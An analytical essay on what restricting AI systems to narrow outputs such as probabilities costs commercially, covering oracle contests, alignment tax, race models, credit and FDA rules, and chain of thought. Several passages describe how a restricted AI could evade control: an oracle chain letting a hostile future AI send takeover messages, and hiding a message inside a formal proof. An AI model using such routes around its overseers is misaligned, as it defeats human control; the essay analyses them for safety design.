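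Two entrants shared the low-bandwidth prize. One, who posted as William_S, wanted help criticising plans for building a safe AI. People write a list of possible lines of criticism, and the oracle picks one. They then spend a fixed time on that line and on another chosen at random, and the oracle is rewarded if its pick proves more useful. With 32 lines on the list, the answer takes 5 bits. The other winner, Wei Dai, would ask where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The answer is a point on Earth plus a kind of place to search, such as a basement or a browser history. If the planet is divided into 10-metre squares and there are ten kinds of place, the answer takes about 46 bits. Wei Dai described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state", so even a short answer can give its owner a great deal of power.

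Other entrants suggested finding the worst bug in a program, the most overlooked comment on the forum, or the neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster. In each case the oracle identifies something and people do the remaining work. Few-bit answers are most useful for such tasks, because searching a long list takes people a lot of time, while checking one item may take very little. The evacuation answer is wider than it seems, because it carries 100 bits if it can be any combination of 100 neighbourhoods.

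Wei Dai also won the counterfactual prize, for a group of entries that included asking the oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety research forum. In an erasure, an automatic system compares the prediction with the posts people went on to write. Armstrong found that the best counterfactual suggestions all sped up difficult human work by getting the oracle to report what people would have achieved, in answers that run to pages. One entrant proposed asking what a committee would recommend doing next and then doing it, which turns the oracle into an agent.

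The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to a user called cousin_it for spotting a flaw. An oracle might predict a message that people will write in a week's time, and that message might include another oracle's prediction for the week after. A chain of such messages could carry information back from decades ahead. If a hostile AI arose anywhere along the chain, it could write a message designed to help it take over the present. The remedy that came out of the discussion was for people to stop using oracles after any erasure, for as long as those oracles look ahead. One participant suggested "erasure insurance" to compensate the clients who would have to wait. Even with insurance, a company that stopped answering for a month would lose those clients to a rival.

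Contest entrants argued that an oracle would not manipulate because manipulation would not raise its reward. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead wanted arguments about which model training would actually find. A network trained on a particular reward may not pursue that reward, or may pursue other goals as well. A reader of *Oracle paper* had already asked whether Armstrong was just assuming that the AI would play nice. Armstrong answered that he was assuming designers could give the oracle an episodic reward and train it accordingly. This is a large assumption, and without it the counterfactual design loses most of its protection. The low-bandwidth design keeps some, because a short list of answers limits the oracle's output whatever its goals.

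### Are safe answers too weak to matter?

If designers keep tightening the restrictions, they may make a system that is safe because it can do hardly anything. *Relevant limited AI*, another page on LessWrong, describes an oracle in a shielded box that may only output formal proofs of theorems it is given. A simple program checks each proof, reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and discards the proof. People learn one trustworthy bit, that the theorem is provable. The page objects that nobody has proposed a plan for preventing a catastrophe that needs only this ability, and that the oracle doesn't stop others from building less restricted AI.

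Letting the oracle choose the theorems would make it more useful, since finding the right thing to prove is often harder than proving it. But a system that proposes theorems about topics such as the design of future AI again has a rich output channel, which it could use to influence what people build. Publishing the proofs creates a similar problem. When a contest entrant assumed that a valid formal proof could not contain a hidden message, Armstrong replied that he could easily hide one by adding unnecessary steps.

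The objection sets a very high standard, though, since a product can sell without saving the world. Customers' willingness to pay for short answers matters more for competition, and in forecasting they already pay for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them, so its figures are better evidence of parity than of superiority. In September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs took first,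 second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition.

A trader can act on a bare probability by comparing it with the market price, and can later check it against the outcome. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen told The Straits Times in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. One developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user would earn. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, has gained a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 since June.

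Decisions about policy or research need more. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 blog post, lists what AI forecasters have yet to master. About a year earlier, the institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. The experts the blogger consulted thought AI forecasters were still behind the top superforecasters on these. Nobody has shown that they predict well decades ahead, and they have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, in 2026, though that summer the best human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance of this happening by the end of the year.

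A decision-maker also wants to know what an action would cause, and a single conditional probability can be misleading. A bad economy might help the opposition win an election and then continue afterward, making the opposition look responsible. One remedy is to request a separate forecast for every combination of the other factors that matter. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At 10 bits each, the answers total about 10,000 bits and are useful only when combined. This kind of analysis would still be possible under a cap on the size of each answer, but not under a cap on linked questions.

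## What does a restricted output cost, and when does competition punish it?

A trader on a prediction market loses very little when a system's outputs are capped, but a scientist who wants a trial protocol loses almost everything the system could have offered. AI safety researchers call such losses an alignment tax. The EA Forum, a discussion site, defines this as the additional loss from making AI aligned (roughly, making it do what people intend), relative to unaligned AI. The loss can be in performance, money or time. According to the same page, Paul Christiano distinguishes between trying to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them one at a time or helping a group agree to accept it together, and trying to reduce it through research.

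In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) distinguishes two ways a safe design can be competitive. It is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the same distinction to predictors.

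For the Scientist AI, rewriting the data and changing the training objective reduce training competitiveness. Limiting the outputs costs almost nothing to implement and reduces only performance competitiveness. A developer could therefore struggle to sell a predictor even if it was cheap to train.

### What a narrow output costs

The cost of a narrow output has three parts: the tasks the system cannot do, the time people spend reading its answers and acting on them, and any loss of accuracy. Suppose a customer has 100 tasks a day, each worth $10 if the result is right. A system with wide outputs completes them all unaided and gets 95% right, which is worth $950. A system that outputs only probabilities can do 40 of the tasks and gets 90% of those right. For each of the 40, a person paid $30 an hour needs six minutes to read the probability and act on it. The customer gets $360 of correct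 results, pays $120 for the person's time and keeps $240. The table breaks down the $710 difference.

| Part of the cost | Arithmetic | Dollars a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the system cannot do | 60 × $9.50 | 570 |
| Human time | 40 × $3 | 120 |
| Lost accuracy | 40 × $0.50 | 20 |
| Total | | 710 |

These numbers are illustrative and would differ for other customers. A hedge fund that needs only probabilities loses no tasks to the restriction. If its software trades automatically on each probability, the fund needs no human time either, but the predictor's output then directly controls trades.

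The example also leaves out the damage that errors do. Suppose the person catches all of the restricted system's mistakes, while the wide system's five mistakes a day go uncaught and cause further losses. If those losses average more than $142 per mistake, the restricted system is the better buy, even for a customer who cares only about money. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues more generally that safety is part of performance, because nobody wants an unsafe agent, and recommends measuring the trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real use.

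### The economic argument for agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes two arguments that restricted systems will lose, one of them economic. Branwen writes that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get excellent advice about which route to drive. A tool supplies something short of the result customers want, so somebody still has to do the rest.

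That somebody also slows things down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit on how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, and the model becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

This factor stays below 1/h however large k becomes. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision a trading program makes. With h = 0.5 the limit is 2, so no improvement in the model can more than double the speed.

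The same formula shows how the slowdown from human review changes as models improve. For example, a task might need ten minutes of computing and ten minutes of review.

| Model | Computing time | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times faster |
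| 100 times faster | 0.1 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 101 times faster |

The reviewer works at the same pace in every row. The restriction becomes a greater disadvantage because everything around the reviewer gets faster, so a developer that can tolerate it this year may not be able to in three years.

The law applies to the delay on a single task whose steps happen in sequence. A company that cares about volume can hire ten reviewers and complete ten times as many tasks, although each task still takes as long. It can also review only one task in ten, which cuts the average review time to one minute and raises the limit on the average speed-up from 2 to 20. Restrictions are likely to loosen this way, because a company can get most of the gain without abolishing human review. In some work, the delay hardly matters. If a drug trial takes a year, an hour spent reading a prediction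 about it adds about 0.01%.

Branwen adds that human review may stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, players were increasingly winning because of their human opponents' mistakes, sometimes a click on the wrong square. Chess suits this argument unusually well because its rules define exactly what counts as winning, whereas a reviewer of a trial protocol may know about a purpose or a danger that nobody described to the system.

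### The cognitive argument

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better when it can choose what to compute, which examples to study and which experiments to run. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest effective dose of a drug, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test shows only whether one dose worked. If they fix the doses in advance, they need about 1,000 tests to find it to the nearest milligram. If they choose each dose after seeing the last result, they can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests. Branwen cites theoretical results with gains of this kind.

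This large gain doesn't require giving an AI control of the laboratory. In his April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio pointed out that a good probabilistic predictor can also estimate information gain, or how much a proposed experiment would reduce uncertainty. A person can then run the most informative test. Each recommended dose takes about 10 bits to communicate, and the researchers still need 10 tests instead of 1,000. They lose only the time someone takes to read each recommendation between tests. By Amdahl's law, how much that delay matters depends on its share of the total time.

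Much of what Branwen counts as action happens inside the computer. A network makes a choice, in some sense, when it attends to one part of an image or computes for longer on a hard question, but a system that outputs only probabilities can do both. Branwen's argument is stronger for systems that learn from the results of their own choices. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from who won.

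YouTube's recommendation system used to predict which video a user would watch next. YouTube then moved to reinforcement learning, which rewards choices for their results. The work's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because it could lead users "toward a different state". The system still output a choice of videos, so customers would have noticed no new kind of product, even though it had gone from predicting people to influencing them. Competition can therefore put pressure on training even where the output channel stays narrow, and a rule about outputs would miss the effect of that pressure.

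LawZero's training deliberately gives up this source of improvement. Bengio replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that the predictor can learn from records of what happened when other agents acted. Those records can make up for much of the loss, but they have gaps. Branwen notes that Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the data tried them. A system that plays its own games encounters such positions and learns how to respond. Nobody yet knows how much a large Scientist AI would lose by learning only from records.

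### Can an agent always do what a tool does?

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no actions except communicating. Where actions don't help, it does as well as the tool, and where they do help, it does better. In symbols, if T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V measures how good the result is, then

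max V over A ≥ max V over T

The inequality is correct, because adding options never lowers the value of the best one. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Branwen says real agents can match it only if they have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. The argument also requires the agent to choose by the same V that its owner cares about.

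Errors are the simplest way for this to fail. An agent that is wrong about when to act can do worse than a system that never acts, as in the example where each mistake cost more than $142. Liability can also reverse the comparison, because a larger set of outputs can cost more even when the extra options go unused. A hospital that installs software able to change prescriptions has to test, insure and monitor it, even if the software never changes one.

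The most serious failure comes from training. An agent told only to answer questions still has whatever goals it picked up in training. If those goals differ from its owner's, giving the agent more options makes the worst outcome worse. The proof treats an agent that keeps quiet as equivalent to a tool, but the whole case for the Scientist AI depends on the two being different.

Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". On this view, buyers will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. This claim is more modest and more believable than the proof. The strength of the pressure depends on how much customers gain from wider outputs and who bears the losses from mistakes.

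### A game between two developers

A small game shows how these amounts determine what companies do. Two developers, A and B, sell restricted predictors, and each can keep its outputs narrow or widen them. Each cell of the table gives A's profit, then B's.

| | B restricts | B widens |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 50, 50 | 5, 65 |
| A widens | 65, 5 | 20, 20 |

If B restricts, A earns 65 by widening and 50 by restricting. If B widens, A earns 20 by widening and 5 by restricting. A therefore earns 15 more by widening in either case, and the same is true for B. Both widen and earn 20 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had restricted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

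These payoffs follow if, for example, a developer that widens takes customers worth 30 from its rival, and each decision to widen costs both developers 15 through accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust. A developer that widens alone then gets 50 + 30 − 15 = 65, and its rival gets 50 − 30 − 15 = 5. If both widen, the customers they take from each other cancel out, and each gets 50 − 15 − 15 = 20.

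Restricting becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the expected penalty for widening is above 15. With an expected penalty of 20, a developer that widens earns only 45 against a restricted rival and 0 against a wide one. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If regulators catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 150, three times what a developer earns when both restrict.

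A small enough alignment tax makes the penalty unnecessary. If widening wins customers worth only 10, a developer that widens alone earns 50 + 10 − 15 = 45, less than the 50 it had. Its restricted rival earns 25, more than the 20 it would get by widening too. Both developers therefore restrict their outputs without any rule. In general, a developer has no incentive to widen when the customers it would win are worth less than its own share of the harm.

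The game leaves out new business. Suppose widening also brings in customers worth 40 whom neither developer served before. A developer that widens alone now earns 105, so the penalty has to exceed 55 to make restraint, which earns 50, the better choice. But if both widen, each earns 60, so neither has a reason to ask for a penalty. I think this is closer to the real market, in which companies earn a great deal from text and agents. Much of the harm may also fall on people outside the game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a market failure, because companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

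Repetition helps the developers restrain each other. Suppose each restricts as long as the other does, and widens for good once the other has widened. Cheating then earns 65 once and 20 in every later period, compared with a steady 50. If a developer values next period's profit at a fraction δ of this period's, restraint pays when

50 ≥ 65(1 − δ) + 20δ

which means that δ must be at least one third. Even a fairly impatient company would pass that test. But if the rival takes four periods to notice, the cheater collects 65 four times, and δ must be at least 0.76. A new public product is easy to notice. A private contract, or wider outputs for a company's own staff, could stay hidden for much longer.

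### What race models add

The game above fixes the profits in advance. Formal race models show where the advantage of cutting precautions comes from and how it changes with the number of competitors. The best-known early one is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so each unit of safety cancels out a unit of ability. That team's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

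Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team wins with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = µ/(en)

or full safety, s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and have a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams have an 80% chance. If two teams mind losing only half as much, so that e = 0.5, they choose full safety. They also do so if µ rises to 2, because differences in ability then matter more than anything they could gain by skimping. This agrees with the two-developer game, in which firms pay a tax that is small beside the other things that decide who wins.

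The model is very simplified, since one team wins everything and each team chooses its level of safety only once. Real developers share a market and can change their outputs every month. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many steps, in which safe developers spend extra resources and unsafe ones move faster.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race of this kind. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.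 The best predictor was the opponent's previous move, with players choosing Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These last two findings come from exploratory analysis of 338 participants, who were not running companies. Still, they suggest that one developer's decision to widen its predictor's output could spread quickly, even among developers who know the danger.

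When developers share the danger, each may prefer to restrict if the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If losing control would be bad enough, each state prefers to pause provided the other does, so the problem is whether they trust each other. The two-developer game changes in the same way if a developer that widens alone earns 45 instead of 65, perhaps because regulators and the press focus on the only offender. Whether both restrict or both widen, neither then gains by switching alone. A developer restricts only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to restrict.

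The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find a similar pattern in a model of two firms that can change speed at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), going faster than safety research exposes both firms to a disaster that ends their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk the firms may race or hold back, and at high risk holding back is the only equilibrium. Restraint is harder when each firm sees the other's progress after a delay, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can stop for good, but if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain.

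This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. With two teams and µ = e = 1, the chance of disaster in their model rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know their abilities. But their teams learn how close the race is and then choose once, without being able to respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see what a rival does and respond. For output restrictions, it would help most if developers could see what their rivals' systems are allowed to do, whereas learning how capable those systems are might only frighten them.

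Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the gap between private and common interests. Three companies choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is 0.25%, because delaying every company equally doesn't change any company's odds of winning. The rule lengthens the period of fastest progress from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If a head start matters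 half as much, competing companies slow down even without a rule, so the period lasts about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

These results are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set κ so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. The companies' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers, which is where output restrictions hurt most. Two findings should still carry over. One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way, and companies offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but the companies speed up and it ends at 66%. Safer training for a predictor could similarly make developers more willing to widen its outputs.

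A government could also subsidize a careful developer to offset the competitive disadvantage of restricting its predictor's output. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a subsidy typically improves safety if the developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often reduces safety if the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

### Bengio's answer

Bengio accepts that companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He told Fortune (2026) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. He wants to reduce the competitive disadvantage of safety until companies no longer have to choose between safety and competitiveness. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that companies currently have no way to be both competitive and strongly guaranteed to be safe, and that a technique for achieving both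 would benefit them commercially. He agreed with Wiblin that this depends on the technique's cost.

Bengio expects the Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as today's models, because it can use the same kinds of networks, the same raw data and most of the same methods. A separate guardrail as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the computing power needed, although he thinks predicting harm takes less. A company that monitors its agent with a full-size language model already uses about that much. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computing power would make the Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, so a developer would not have to trade one for the other as its models grew.

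Bengio also suggested that the design might be more capable than current ones, because it has to break its reasoning into statements that it can assess separately. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably have invested in the design if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies are so focused on staying competitive that they only make small changes to their current methods. He said a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to a new method and failed would fall behind. Wiblin suggested that a company already losing might take the risk, and Bengio found this plausible. Critics say, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), that frontier models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

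Nearly all of this concerns training competitiveness. On outputs, his plan to turn the predictor into an agent would reduce the competitive disadvantage by widening the output channel. The narrow version still has a market as a guardrail, because a company can add it without taking anything away from its customers.

LawZero next plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing models, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. These experiments could show whether honesty makes a model less accurate. If they test only whether each model judges statements correctly, they will measure the $20 line in the first table and leave out the $690 from human time and from tasks the system cannot do.

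## Why do people want more than a number?

People given only a probability spend some time deciding whether to believe it. Reasons can help them decide, and American regulators already press the makers and users of lending and medical software to provide reasons. Other customers want a plain yes or no, even when the accurate answer is a probability of 0.64. Both demands push developers away from designs that output only probabilities.

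### Reasons for refusing credit

Credit scores are restricted predictors that have sold well for decades. Each score is a single number that shows a lender how risky a borrower is. An American lender may refuse an applicant because of a credit score, but it can't give the score as its explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must notify the applicant and either give specific reasons or explain that the applicant can request them. A statement that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is insufficient under the rule (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*).

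A lender that buys scores from another company cannot work out the reasons for a score from the number alone, so the seller has to send them too. FICO (2013), whose scores most American lenders use, published a list of well over 100 reason codes, each with a standard statement such as "Amount owed on accounts is too high" or "Too many inquiries last 12 months". FICO offered the list as a reference for lenders refusing credit, and wrote the statements with the concerns of two bank regulators in mind.

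A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose any score it used for the refusal and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, listing these factors does not satisfy the regulation. The lender must give the reasons for its own decision, which may include things the score left out.

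Reason codes are a very narrow kind of explanation. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, so a score carries about 9 bits. If the list of reason codes has 150 statements, an ordered selection of four carries log₂(150 × 149 × 148 × 147), or about 29 bits. The legal duty to explain widened the output from 9 bits to about 38, compared with about 1,500 bits for a page of English. People wrote every statement in advance, and the software only picks from the list, much as a low-bandwidth oracle does.

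The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, even those an applicant would find puzzling, such as the age of a car.

Someone still has to choose which factors count as the main ones. The commentary accepts comparing an applicant's points with the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for everyone who applied. In this invented example, an applicant scores 135 points and needs 185.

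| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| Amount owed | 30 | 55 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 27 | 2 | 28 | 3 |

The lender might explain a rejection by listing the two factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. If it compares the applicant with people near the pass mark, those factors are amount owed and payment history, but if it compares them with all applicants, they are payment history and length of credit history. The applicant would learn from the first letter to pay down debt and from the second to wait. Both letters are accurate, even though the scoring system is simple addition. With a neural network, the lender would have far more choice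 in how to explain a score.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe such explanations as highlighting some features and withholding others. This makes them attractive to companies, which can keep the model secret and as complex as they like. It also limits what the reasons can prove. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that a lender could comply with the law by giving such reasons without showing that its basis for deciding was defensible. They would judge that by looking at how people developed the model. Reasons from the Scientist AI would be limited in the same way, because the argument for its safety rests mainly on its training, and no list of reasons for a prediction would reveal how the training went.

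In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The regulation did not change, so a lender whose model is too complex to explain still owes its applicants reasons.

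### When a bare risk score counts as riskier

Medical software may escape regulation as a medical device if a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. A law passed in 2016 sets four conditions, all of which the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

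The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to apply the third condition strictly. Its 2022 guidance, quoted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic, preventive or treatment output. Software that gave such a score was therefore a device, while software that listed options for the doctor to consider could qualify for the exemption. The FDA dropped the sentence about risk scores on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version of the guidance on 29 January.

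Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives one specific output still fails the third condition. But the agency does not intend to enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

| Software | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Ranked list of cancer drugs, with the studies behind the ranking | Not a device |
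| Risk of future heart problems, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, with its basis | No enforcement for now |
| The same risk for the next 24 hours | Regulated device |
| Follow-up options after a mammogram, without the variables that influenced them | Regulated device |

The mammogram software fails only the fourth condition. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and reports how well it performs overall. The doctor has time to think and gets a list instead of an instruction. The FDA would still regulate it, because the doctor cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables mattered most for this patient.

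The 24-hour prediction fails for a different reason. The FDA worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because no alert appeared. Both mistakes are more likely when the doctor has no time to consider anything else, so the agency does not rely on the doctor to catch mistakes in an emergency, however good the explanation is.

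A narrower output can be less safe than a wider one. A doctor who sees only "18% risk" can accept it or ignore it, but if the software also shows that it read the patient's weight as 700 kilograms, the doctor can catch the error. AI safety researchers who want short outputs mainly worry that a system will use its words to manipulate people, while the FDA mainly worries about ordinary mistakes and relies on the reader to find them. Both concerns are reasonable, but they call for opposite designs, and companies currently have to address only the FDA's.

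Developers can still sell a regulated device, but they may first need clearance or approval, which takes time and money. A bare score can therefore cost more to bring to market than the same score with reasons, which adds to the alignment tax on probability-only designs. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the 2026 guidance also makes the reasons cheaper to supply, since it recommends a summary at a suitable level of detail and cautions against overloading the doctor.

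The guidance doesn't require a model to write anything, though. People can write most of the material once, including the intended patients, data sources and validation results, and put it on the label. Only the patient-specific information has to change each time, and ordinary code can fill that in, for example by listing the inputs and marking any that are missing. So a probability-only predictor could meet much of the demand if its developer added fixed text around the number. It would be harder to show which variables influenced the prediction, and for a large neural network that may be what the doctor most needs.

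### The reasoning that already exists

There is also pressure to widen the output channel because language models are often more accurate when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which raised the score of Google's largest model at the time on a set of school maths problems from 18% to 57%.

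How much a model gains from writing out its steps depends heavily on the question. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out the steps helped a great deal in mathematics and formal logic and much less elsewhere. On an exam covering dozens of subjects, models did almost as well when they answered immediately, except on questions that involved an equals sign. A predictor for medical facts might therefore lose little by answering in one pass, while one for engineering could lose most of its value.

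Models are also getting better at answering without written steps. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models maths problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, solved half of the problems that would take a strong student about three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. The model itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more reliable than the times themselves. Without written reasoning, models were still far from solving problems that take a person hours.

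LawZero's design has the same two modes, since the predictor can answer in one pass or work through the Explainer's statements first. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture. A network might initially have only weak confidence that it is true, but a good proof sketch can justify much more. Suppose the predictor would give the conjecture a 60% chance of being true in one pass. It then works through a ten-step sketch and gives each step a 99% chance of being right if the steps before it are. The chance that all ten hold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the conjecture is at least that likely to be true.

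By this point the system has already written the proof sketch. The operator can discard it and release only the number, which keeps the output narrow and loses no accuracy. But showing the sketch to the user requires only a small change to the scaffold. A customer who knows the sketch is on the operator's servers will ask to see it, and the operator will find it hard to refuse on grounds of cost.

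Competition can also lead a company to hide reasoning. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for not showing users the raw chain of thought of its first reasoning model. Rivals could have trained their own models on it. Users still got an explanation in the form of a summary written by the model, which was about as wide a channel as the raw text and one step further from the actual computation.

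### What explanations do to readers

An explanation can help a reader find an AI's mistakes, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested which effect was larger. People judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The AI's help improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

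Those explanations mostly highlighted words in the text or gave short reasons, whereas language models now write fluent paragraphs. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge such text. Participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and consistently overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, for example by expressing doubt where it was unsure, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

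That result supports using numbers. The model had useful information about its own reliability that its normal prose hid, and a probability would have conveyed it directly in about 10 bits.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer by opening its sources or noticing contradictions in its explanation.

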